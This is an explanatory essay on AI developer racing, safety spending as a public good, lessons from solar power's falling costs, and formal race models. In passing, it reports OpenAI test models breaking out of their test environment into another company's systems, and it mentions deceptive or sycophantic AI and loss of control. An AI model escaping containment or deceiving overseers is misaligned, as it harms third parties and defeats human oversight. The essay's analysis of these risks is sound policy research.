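# Competition between AI developers, investment in safety, and avoiding catastrophe as a global public good

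## What AI developers compete for and what safety costs them

AI companies, and the states that host or back them, compete to build more capable AI sooner than their rivals. This matters for safety because the fastest developers get most of the gains from speed, while a serious failure could harm people who had no part in the race. For about a decade, economists and AI researchers have asked whether this competition leads developers to spend less on safety than they themselves would like.

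A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI systems among the most capable in existence. In late 2026 three American companies lead: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, places Meta and SpaceX (the maker of Grok) well behind them, and thinks access to capital is now narrowing the field to Anthropic and Google. That judgement is more about money than model quality, and ChatGPT still dominates among consumers. The main rivals outside the United States are Chinese developers, which release many of their models as open weights that anyone can download and run. These models are closing the gap with American ones, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

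### What being first is worth

AI developers compete most visibly for revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Revenue attracts capital, which buys chips, and Pejic thinks cash in this industry often converts directly into better models. When Anthropic first filed to go public, the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that analysts thought going first could be decisive, because investors might not have the appetite for two such offerings at once. Anthropic went first and raised $107 billion from the offering and a private placement. Pejic argues that OpenAI's path to the stock market has since narrowed.

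Other advantages of an early lead predate AI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that an early leader can sign up customers who later find it costly to switch, and can get scarce hardware, data and research talent before its competitors do. AI adds a newer advantage, because the product can help build its successor. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, concludes that Anthropic's business plan rests on AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get there. If that is right, a lead in models could turn into a lead in research speed. Axios reported that American policymakers and laboratories fear that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China. A government would have reason to care who leads if, as Askell and colleagues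 imagine, one company's tools for cyberattack and defence were a decade ahead of everyone else's.

The size of the first-mover advantage is uncertain. Followers can copy the leader's research, and they enter a market that they understand better and whose rules have had time to settle. Askell and colleagues cite business research in which these late-mover advantages often outweigh the advantages of being first. They present their own analysis as one of the more pessimistic cases, where being first is worth at least a moderate amount. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue despite starting 2025 far behind, with about $1 billion in annualised revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $17 billion to OpenAI's $10 billion, so OpenAI's early lead in customers did not secure its position. These figures are little evidence of whether a lead in self-improving systems would be as easy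 to overturn. The race may also have no finish line, in which case a developer still has reason to hurry whenever the gap to its nearest rival is small.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophe would be much larger than the ordinary harms AI systems already cause, such as biased credit decisions. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. People could misuse AI to attack infrastructure or to cause harm involving biology. Highly autonomous AI might also take harmful actions at scale because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

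Some authors define the danger more narrowly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), defines it as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

On either definition, the harm is too big for the responsible company to pay for. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic incident. This affects the company's incentives as well as the victims, because a company can lose at most what it owns. A disaster costing a thousand times the company's value costs it no more than one that just bankrupts it. For this reason, Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

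### The parts of safety investment

Safety investment is the staff, computing power and testing time that a developer devotes to lowering the chance of serious harm, plus any delay it accepts for that purpose. Researchers sometimes call the total an "alignment tax", which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defines as the computation and time that slow development. Some parts of this investment slow development much more than others.

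Staff time is the simplest thing developers give up for safety. Good researchers are scarce, and while they study how models fail, they aren't making models more capable. Some safety research also makes models more useful, so an hour spent on safety sets capability work back by less than an hour on average. Safety work still slows development as long as the same people or chips would have sped it up more elsewhere.

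Computing power ("compute") is easier to measure. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Safety's share of all the company's compute would be lower. But the 6% figure also understates the effort, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, a caveat from Anthropic reported in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). For comparison, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, on aligning superintelligent systems.

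Whether spending more compute on safety slows a developer depends on where the compute comes from. Gan divides a laboratory's chips among capability research (initially 50%), safety research (5%) and serving customers (45%). If the extra safety compute comes from serving customers, new capabilities still arrive on schedule, but customers get less service. If it comes from capability research, capabilities advance more slowly, but the slowdown is proportionally smaller than the cut in compute, because Gan assumes that the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the compute used. Halving the compute for capability research reduces its pace to about 71% of what it was.

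Suppose the laboratory makes a more modest change under the same assumptions, doubling its safety share from 5 to 10 percent by cutting capability research from 50 to 45 percent. The pace would fall by about 5 percent. In Gan's scenario, the laboratory goes from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts in 18 months, and this change would add about 18 days. That is a small delay for twice the safety compute, although 18 days could matter in a close race.

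However, laboratories may have less customer compute to redirect than Gan's split suggests. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates its proposal for slowing AI development with a laboratory that gives customers only 19% of its compute and capability research 64%. Gan also notes that at least 73% of one frontier laboratory's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. Moreover, taking compute from customers avoids delay only because Gan treats the growth of the laboratory's compute as fixed. If revenue pays for next year's chips, as Pejic's account of the industry implies, turning customers away today will slow a developer's research later.

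Testing and deliberate delays directly lengthen development schedules, and events in 2026 provide some figures. Anthropic postponed training a new base model by more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). OpenAI stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in the summer, after models under test had broken out of their test environment and into another company's systems. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This monitoring applies to OpenAI's riskiest work and increases the compute that work requires by about a fifth. A pause may delay a developer by less than its full length, since other work continues (OpenAI ran smaller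 training jobs in the meantime). Still, one security upgrade at Anthropic delayed a training run by more than the 18 days mentioned above.

A developer that withholds a finished model gives up sales. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. A developer that holds back such a model can still use it in its own research, so its progress on capability need not slow. Refusing to build a system, or limiting what it can do, also mainly reduces revenue.

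Developers can recover some of their safety spending, since customers may pay more for reliable products and avoiding accidents avoids lawsuits. The safety measures that set a developer back in the race are those that take calendar time or compute away from capability research.

### Externality, public good, free riding

Three ideas from economics recur throughout the debate. The first is the externality, a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on others, so the person choosing does not take it into account. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes. The buyer bears some of the danger and may refuse to pay for such a car, but pedestrians, who had no part in the sale, bear some of it too. The counterpart in AI is the hazard externality, the part of the catastrophe risk created by one developer's speed that other parties bear.

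A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for everyone who walks past, however many there are. A public good is global when it benefits the whole world, and avoiding an AI catastrophe seems to be one.

Free riding is enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. Someone who listens every day to a donation-funded radio station but never donates is free riding, even if they hope the station survives. Similarly, a developer can want the world to avoid catastrophe and still prefer that its rivals do the slow and expensive safety work.

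### Two payoff tables

Developers who want the same outcome may still fail to produce it, depending on how each would respond to the other. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to be "careful" (keep up an acceptable level of safety investment) or "fast" (cut it to gain speed). Each cell below gives the value of the outcome to A, then to B. The numbers are illustrative.

The first table is a prisoner's dilemma:

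| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer A expects developer B to be careful, A expects a payoff of 3 from being careful and 4 from going fast, so it goes fast. If A expects B to go fast, it expects 0 from being careful and 1 from going fast, so it still goes fast. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had been careful.

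The second table differs only in the payoff to a developer that is fast while the other is careful, which drops from 4 to 2:

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A fast | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game of the kind game theorists call a stag hunt. A now does best by matching B, whether B is careful or fast. The payoff from winning by cutting corners might drop for several reasons. A developer that wins this way is exposed to the danger it creates, and if that exposure is great enough, the win is worth less than sharing a safe outcome. Legal liability, regulation and customers who avoid unsafe products also lower this payoff.

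An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which neither party can gain by changing its own choice alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one, with both developers fast. The coordination game has two in which each developer settles on a definite choice, one with both careful and a worse one with both fast. Developers may end up in the worse one even if neither prefers it, only because each expects the other to be fast.

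If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, the expected payoff of care for A is 3*p* in both tables. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff of speed is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is always higher, so A chooses speed however much it trusts B. In the coordination game, the expected payoff of speed is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so care is the better choice when *p* exceeds one half.

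The tables simplify a lot. Real developers choose degrees of care, can't see one another's choices clearly, and may neglect safety without deciding to. They also interact repeatedly, and the prospect of later retaliation can make a prisoner's dilemma more like the game in the second table. This is one reason Askell and colleagues think one-shot games make the problem look worse than it is.

In both tables, a developer that is careful alone gets 0. Axios called the situation of the AI laboratories in 2026 a classic prisoner's dilemma because whoever slows down alone risks defeat, but that is also true in the coordination game. The two games differ in how a developer would act if it were sure that its rivals would be careful, and public statements are weak evidence about that. For instance, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the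 company would expect its figures, including the split of its compute, to shift if developers coordinated on pacing (deliberately advancing capabilities more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up). A developer in the coordination game would say this sincerely, but one in the prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say it, in the hope that others slow down first.

Much of the disagreement about racing, and about what could stop it, concerns which table describes AI. If the competition is a coordination game, as in the second table, developers mainly need good reason to believe that the others will be careful. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the first, that belief is not enough, and something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for going fast. Anything that would solve the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the coordination game, but the reverse is not true.

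## Why competition made solar power cheap but may not make AI safe

Climate change resembles an AI race in its incentives. Every country gains from burning cheap fuel while the whole world shares the damage, and a country that cuts its emissions alone pays the full cost for a small part of the benefit. Yet manufacturers competing for sales made solar panels and batteries so cheap that companies now install them for profit. Whether competition could also make AI safe depends on why those costs fell and what the manufacturers were selling.

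### How a learning curve works

In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright noticed that aeroplanes became cheaper to build in a regular way as manufacturers built more of them. Economists call this pattern Wright's law, or the learning curve. It relates the cost of one unit to the total number of units ever produced:

c(x) = c(1) · x⁻ᵇ

Here c(1) is the cost of the first unit, c(x) is the cost of a unit once total output has reached x, and b is a positive number that is larger when costs fall faster. Doubling total output multiplies the unit cost by 2⁻ᵇ, whatever x is, so each doubling cuts the cost by the same share, 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. Researchers call this share the learning rate, as in *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), which applies investment theory to technologies whose costs fall this way.

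Suppose the first unit costs 100 and the learning rate is 20%, so that b is about 0.32. The second unit costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51. After ten doublings, total output is 1,024 units and the cost is 100 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 11. The first doubling takes one extra unit and the tenth takes 512, so costs fall steadily over time only if output keeps growing by a steady percentage.

Solar power has grown like that for decades. According to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022), the energy it supplies rose by an average of 44% a year over 30 years, doubling about every 23 months. At that rate of growth, a learning rate of 20% implies that costs fall by about 11% a year. The actual decline was close to 10%.

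### What happened to the cost of solar panels and batteries

Our World in Data's *Learning curves* reports that solar panels cost $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, a fall of 99.6%. It also gives an average learning rate, the fall in price each time total capacity doubles, of 20.2% across many studies. The two prices imply a somewhat faster rate of about 24%, since total capacity doubled almost 21 times in between.

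Lithium-ion batteries have a similar record. Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, collected 25 price series and found that battery cells had become about 97% cheaper, after inflation, since they went on sale in 1991. The price fell by 20% with each doubling of the total market. Earlier estimates of this learning rate had ranged from 14% to 30%. The difference compounds, so after ten doublings a rate of 14% leaves the price at 22% of its starting level, while a rate of 30% leaves it below 3%.

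Prices don't fall every year. Battery pack prices rose by 5% in 2026, to $117 per kilowatt-hour, only the second annual increase since 2010, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). Packs were still 92% cheaper than in 2010.

It is harder to show that production caused these declines, because lower prices also increase sales and therefore production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested learning curves on 51 products and technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) and found that the curves forecast costs reasonably well. But simply assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year tended to work about as well, because total output usually grows so smoothly that its effect is hard to distinguish from the effect of time.

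The Second World War provides a better test, because demand for weapons depended on the war rather than on their price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied this period and found, according to Our World in Data, that prices fell faster as weapons production surged and that the decline slowed again after the war. This is fairly good evidence that production can drive costs down, at least for manufactured goods.

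*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) models the cost of solar panels using variables such as panel efficiency, silicon use and factory size, and calculates how much each contributed to the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. Research and development contributed most. Economies of scale contributed almost as much after 2001, when a typical factory's yearly output grew from about 13 megawatts to 1,000. Learning in the narrow sense, meaning small improvements from repeating routine work, had only a small effect, so "learning curve" is a slightly misleading name for the fall in cost.

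Governments created much of the market that paid for this progress. Some guaranteed a price for solar electricity, and others required utilities to buy a share of their power from renewable sources. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that such policies account for about 60% of the fall in cost. The estimate is rough, because it assumes that private companies produced half of the gains from research. If private research had contributed nothing, which they consider unlikely, the policies would still account for about a third.

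Most technologies have no such record. Way and colleagues note that fossil fuel prices, adjusted for inflation, are about the same as they were 140 years ago. For nuclear fission, *Too cheap to meter?* (2026) gives learning rates from 2% to 15%, depending on country and reactor design, and notes that some researchers have found rising costs. Carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide and stores it underground, has been in commercial use for 50 years without getting cheaper.

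### Why rivalry between manufacturers helped the climate

Solar panels replace coal and gas, so selling them reduces emissions even if neither the seller nor the buyer cares about the climate. Anything that makes panels more attractive to buyers reduces emissions further, and competition did this by lowering prices. The expansion of manufacturing, above all in China, left producers with thin margins and pushed prices close to the cost of production, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *USD 480 Billion Fossil-Fuel Costs Avoided by Renewable Energy Boom in 2025*. Evelina Stoikou, who heads the research team behind BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), credited "cut-throat competition" for the fall in battery prices.

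By 2025, electricity from large solar plants cost around $40 per megawatt-hour worldwide, less than half as much as electricity from new gas plants, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in ‘firm LCOE’*. That comparison leaves out the cost of supplying power when the sun isn't shining. Where solar is still cheaper with that cost included, a utility gains by building it whatever other utilities do, even if they all keep burning coal. This is a bigger change than turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which each party would still need to trust the others to cooperate.

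Carbon capture has never had this advantage. It raises a plant's costs without changing the electricity it sells, so a power company that doesn't install it can undercut one that does. Competition between power companies therefore discourages carbon capture unless a law or a carbon price makes emitting expensive.

AI developers compete by offering more capable models than their rivals, or equally capable ones for less money. This competition lowers the price of any given level of capability and speeds up the arrival of more capable models. Some safety work also improves the product, but much of it is more like carbon capture than solar panels. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour, for example, adds time and expense without making the model more useful to the customer. Competition rewards restraint even less, because a developer can't sell a system it decides not to build.

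The 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* is mostly hopeful about the comparison, but it argues that safe AI is unlikely ever to be economically superior to unsafe AI. Clean technologies can now win on price, even among people who don't care about the climate. The essay suggests that the control of nuclear weapons may be a better model. An energy researcher writing in the magazine Resources goes further, claiming that without federal rules AI companies have "no incentive to slow". That is too strong, because developers share in the danger and sometimes accept delays, as Anthropic did when it improved its protection against theft. However, they earn nothing from the benefits of safety that go to everyone else.

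The comparison favours AI in one respect. Moving the world off fossil fuels takes many trillions of dollars, and according to the same 2023 essay, the cost of AI safety measures should be trivial by comparison. Safety may therefore not need to get 99% cheaper before developers are willing to pay for it. But the main drawback of some measures is delay, and their price in dollars is a poor guide to how much that delay hurts a developer in a race.

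### Steinhardt's case for cheaper oversight

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems, is more optimistic about the lessons from clean energy. He agrees that commercial pressure and racing limit what safety teams inside AI companies can achieve. He proposes building technology that makes AI systems easier to measure and cheaper to oversee. He argues that governments can't regulate what they can't measure, and that good practices don't become standard until they are cheap.

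One of Steinhardt's examples of measurement is methane. Oil and gas operations leaked large amounts of it until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space. Once satellites could trace a leak to a particular site, operators began to repair major leaks within days, and the European Union later required satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. He would like similar visibility for AI behaviour such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Developers already compete for the top positions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and advertise their results. A trusted ranking of behaviour could give them a reason to compete on that too, much as official fuel-efficiency ratings made efficiency a selling point for cars.

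His clearest example of falling costs is pasteurisation, which means heating milk to kill germs. Subsidised milk depots first showed that there was a market for safe milk. Commercial investment then drove down the cost until safe milk was the cheap default. Mandatory standards have since greatly reduced typhoid outbreaks.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, are still expensive to evaluate. METR, which tests frontier models, often spends months of staff time on a single set of evaluations. It has to find out how long people take to do the same tasks, run the model many times and read through the results to see why it failed. Transluce has built a tool called Docent to speed up this kind of analysis, and Steinhardt reports that working through many users' problems has made it cheaper and better. He admits that the market is immature. Most customers want checks for toxic language,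 invented facts or compliance with rules, and demand for tests of subtler failures is only emerging. He sees this as a reason to invest now, as early backers of solar power did before it could compete.

Cheaper oversight could also remove a reason for secrecy. Companies hesitate to show outsiders their models and training data because rivals might learn from them. Steinhardt proposes secure computing environments where an auditor can test a model without being able to copy it.

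Pasteurisation supports a narrower conclusion than solar power does. A dairy always saves money by not heating its milk, which is presumably why the mandatory standards were useful even after the process had become cheap. People who drink bad milk also get ill themselves, so they have a reason to pay for safe milk. But an AI company's customers would bear only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe, so they have much less reason to pay extra to prevent one.

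Making safety cheaper would still help. In the prisoner's dilemma table above, a developer that goes fast while its rival is careful gets 4, compared with 3 if both are careful. Part of that advantage is the money and time it saves on safety. If safety became cheap enough to bring that payoff below 3, the game would become a coordination game. Cheap tests also make a legal requirement easier to accept and enforce. Steinhardt is mainly concerned with technology that makes governance possible, so his argument doesn't require safety to win in the market without any rules.

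### Which safety work could get cheaper

A safety activity can follow a learning curve only if people do it repeatedly in a similar form and somebody pays for the repetitions. Safety activities differ a lot in how well they meet these conditions.

Evaluation is a good candidate for a fall in costs like solar power's, because developers test every new model, many of the tests are alike, and software can take over a growing part of the work. But it is hard to know what a cheaper test is worth. A solar panel's output can be measured in watts, whatever the panel cost, but safety has no comparable unit, and a test could become cheaper while getting worse at finding the dangers that matter. Newer models may also need harder tests. Way and colleagues describe something similar in oil and gas, where extraction technology improved enormously but companies had to move on to less accessible deposits,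 so prices stayed about the same for more than a century. Evaluation tools could likewise improve every year without making an adequate test any cheaper.

Monitoring, or checking what a model does while it works, involves far more repetition because a developer can apply it to every task, so its cost per task could fall substantially. But its effect on competition depends on its cost relative to the cost of the work, and the work is getting cheaper too.

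The temptation to skip safety shrinks only if safety gets cheaper faster than capability does. Suppose monitoring costs 20 for every 100 spent on the work it covers, roughly the overhead OpenAI reports for its riskiest work. Suppose also that the work gets 20% cheaper each time the number of tasks doubles, so that after ten doublings, work that cost 100 costs about 11. If monitoring gets cheaper at the same rate, it will cost about 2, which is still a fifth of the cost of the work. If its cost falls by only 10% per doubling, it will cost 7, or about 65% of the cost of the work, and a rival that skips it will have a larger relative advantage than before. If its cost falls by 30% per doubling, the overhead shrinks to about 5%. These learning rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

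Developers have the strongest commercial incentive to improve reliability. Customers want models that follow instructions and don't delete their files, and each failure they report helps the developer fix the next version. Some of the same research probably makes a loss of control less likely. But customers pay to avoid failures that they notice and that hurt them. A model could satisfy them completely and still be dangerous in circumstances that never come up in ordinary use. Developers also can't learn to prevent an irreversible catastrophe through trial and error.

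Waiting does not become more efficient with practice. A developer that has already delayed ten models for a month each will still lose a month on the eleventh. Delays for testing can shrink if the tests run faster. But a delay meant to give other people time, for instance to repair software flaws that a new model could exploit, has to last as long as they need.

The cost of waiting may even rise. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew so fast in 2026 that a delay costing them a fixed share of their sales would have cost about three and a half times as much in August as in January.

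Declining to train or release a model also becomes more expensive as models become more valuable, because the developer gives up more. A company doesn't build up production experience by declining projects, so turning down one dangerous project does not make it cheaper to turn down the next.

Making safety research more productive could also have the perverse effect of speeding developers up, as it does in some models of the race.

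### Subsidies and the emissions that remain

Solar power is a poor argument for leaving AI safety to the market, because governments paid for it long before it could compete. Climate progress in general has come from what the 2023 essay calls an "ugly mishmash" of efficiency standards, subsidies, research grants and rebates. Companies have often passed up improvements that would have saved them money, such as better insulation, so even profitable measures can need a mandate. Clean energy needed this much help even though its makers had a product to sell, so safety measures that customers don't pay for will probably need more.

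Cheap clean power also hasn't ended emissions. Renewable electricity generation grew by 9.8% in 2024, to 31.7% of the world total, but generation from other sources grew by 1.4%, according to IRENA's *Renewable power generation records its fastest growth ever* (2026). The other sources include nuclear power, so the 1.4% doesn't measure growth in emissions. By these figures, renewables supplied about three quarters of the growth in electricity, but demand grew by more than they added. A cheaper substitute can supply most of a market's growth while use of the harmful product also grows.

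Every tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere reduces warming a little, so replacing even part of the world's fossil fuel helps. Many harms from AI are also gradual, but there may be a threshold beyond which people can no longer control an AI system, and nobody knows where it is. If one uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, careful developers with three quarters of the market would reduce the risk by much less than three quarters.

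Public money could still help spread some safety tools, as it did solar panels. Manufacturers sell panels worldwide, so a government that subsidised its own market helped lower the price for everyone, including countries that had contributed nothing. Free riding was fairly harmless because countries took advantage of the low price by installing solar panels. A government that paid for better evaluation tools and published them would help in much the same way, because developers that took them for free would use them to test their models. Paying some developers to wait would not have this effect, because it would not reduce what developers elsewhere would lose by waiting, and it would give them a better chance of being first.

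## The argument that competition lowers spending on safety

The claim that an AI race makes developers less careful rests on four premises:

1. Safety investment costs speed.
2. Speed raises a developer's chance of winning a large prize.
3. Much of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the company.
4. Nothing outside the race, such as customers, courts or regulators, makes up for this.

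A company with no rivals would still spend too little on safety if outsiders bore most of the harm, because it would not count their losses. Rivals make this worse, since a company that takes time to be careful may lose to one that doesn't. Each developer that cuts spending on safety to get ahead gives the others a reason to do the same. The result can be a race to the bottom, in which competitors keep cutting until all of them are worse off. Askell and colleagues think such a race could continue until winning is barely worth anything, because the winner's own system has become so risky.

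### Does safety cost speed?

Some safety work makes a product better, so a developer racing its competitors might still want to do it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Hallucinations discourage businesses from using AI where mistakes are expensive, so a company that eliminated them would gain a large advantage. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, expects fierce competition to produce a lot of this kind of safety investment.

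This objection narrows the premise but does not refute it. A developer under competitive pressure cuts the work that least helps it win, even if that work helps somewhat. Competition therefore tends to preserve spending on safety work that improves the product and reduce spending on other safety work, such as research on dangers that no customer has yet encountered.

Trout finds a sign of this in a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% of whom wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When a version of the question included biased decisions by AI among its examples of safety problems, about as many respondents wanted more priority for safety, but fewer chose "much more". This suggests that they thought catastrophic risks were especially neglected. The evidence is weak because the survey measured opinions about priorities rather than what companies spend.

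### Does speed win a large prize?

Developers act on what they expect to gain from being first, so their expectations matter more for this argument than the actual gains, which may be small because followers can often copy the leader and catch up. Trout calculates that investors valued OpenAI in March 2025 at roughly 75 times its revenue for the previous year. The heads of the leading companies say advanced AI could decide the fate of humanity, and Trout thinks they mean it and will act accordingly. But such beliefs could also make them more careful, because people who expect AI to be that powerful have more to fear from an accident.

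A firm's fear of failing can affect its spending on safety as much as its hope of winning a prize. Trout draws on a model by economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm can fail because its profits disappoint or because an accident ruins it. The firm spends less on care when poor profits are the greater threat. A start-up that loses money and relies on investors' patience is in that position, since falling behind is a more immediate danger to it than a rare disaster.

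However, the temptation to cut corners on safety is strongest when the contest between developers is close, because moving faster can then change who wins. A developer that is too far ahead to be caught, or too far behind to catch up, has little to gain from more speed.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the argument its first mathematical form. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so increasing safety lowers its score. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

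A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team dislikes a rival's victory. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity also reflects how much better it is commercially to win than to lose, so it doesn't require hatred.

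Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning. The runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level of safety that is lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up has two options:

- It can undercut the leader by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ.
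- It can concede. The leader then wins and succeeds with probability s, so the runner-up's expected payoff is (1 − e)s.

The runner-up is indifferent between these options when

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s = Δ/e.

The leader's safety is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. If the leader were safer, the runner-up would do better to undercut it, and if it were less safe, it would be running a risk it didn't need to run to win.

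With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up could win by reducing its own safety to just under 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2. Conceding gives it half of 0.4, which is also 0.2. If enmity rises to 1 and the lead stays the same, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The runner-up now gets nothing from conceding, so it would undercut the leader if doing so gave it any chance of success.

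The leader wins in both examples, as it would have if both teams had been completely safe, so racing has only added danger. With an enmity of 0.5, complete safety on both sides would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the runner-up, but they end up with 0.4 and 0.2. The leader can't fix this by being completely safe on its own, because the runner-up could then win with a safety level just below 0.8, which would be worth almost 0.8 to it, instead of the 0.5 it would get by losing. The prisoner's dilemma involves the same temptation. With an enmity of 1, the runner-up gets nothing whether the leader is safe or not, so it would have no reason to agree to a safer race once it knew it was behind. It might well have agreed earlier, when it still had a chance of being the leader.

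Sharing the prize would reduce enmity. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by every team to give away part of its winnings. If the winner gave half the prize to causes that all the teams valued as much as their own victory, an enmity of 1 would have the same effect as an enmity of 0.5. In the example above, the leader's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.4.

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less about the race. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in skill matter more to the outcome than cutting corners does. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

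| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities can therefore make a race much more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about its position can't tell whether cutting safety will change the result. If it would have won anyway, the cut only makes its victory more dangerous. A runner-up that knows it is just behind can work out exactly how much safety it has to give up to win, and the leader then has to take fewer precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when nobody knows any capabilities. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other conditions, as the two rows show.

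Extra competitors usually increase the danger. When nobody knows any team's capability, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, going from two teams to five reduces safety from 1 to 0.4. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

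In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI researchers effectively didn't know even their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Public rankings of models have since made it much easier to see who is ahead, which probably moves the industry towards the more dangerous columns of the table. In the model, the harmful information is about capability, so the result doesn't justify secrecy about safety. But keeping capability secret can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

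The direction of the model's effects is more useful than its percentages. A closer race makes the winner less safe, and so does a bigger difference between winning and losing. The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the race happens only once, that a given amount of safety always slows development by the same amount, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Later models relax some of these assumptions.

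### Who would bear the harm

The people who run AI companies would be exposed to a catastrophe like everyone else, but competition could still lead them to cut safety. In the model, teams do so even though a disaster gives every team the worst possible payoff. Their exposure does restrain them, since it is the only reason the runner-up ever concedes, but it isn't enough to make the winner safe. The race lowers safety even though the model includes no harm to outsiders.

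Counting the harm to outsiders makes the problem much bigger. Suppose a shortcut would earn a company $5 billion but create a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that costs the company $1 trillion and everyone else $50 trillion. The company's own expected loss is $1 billion, so it can expect to gain from the shortcut. The expected loss to everyone else, the hazard externality, is $50 billion. Some of the victims might not have been born yet, and Askell and colleagues note that future generations can't penalise a company.

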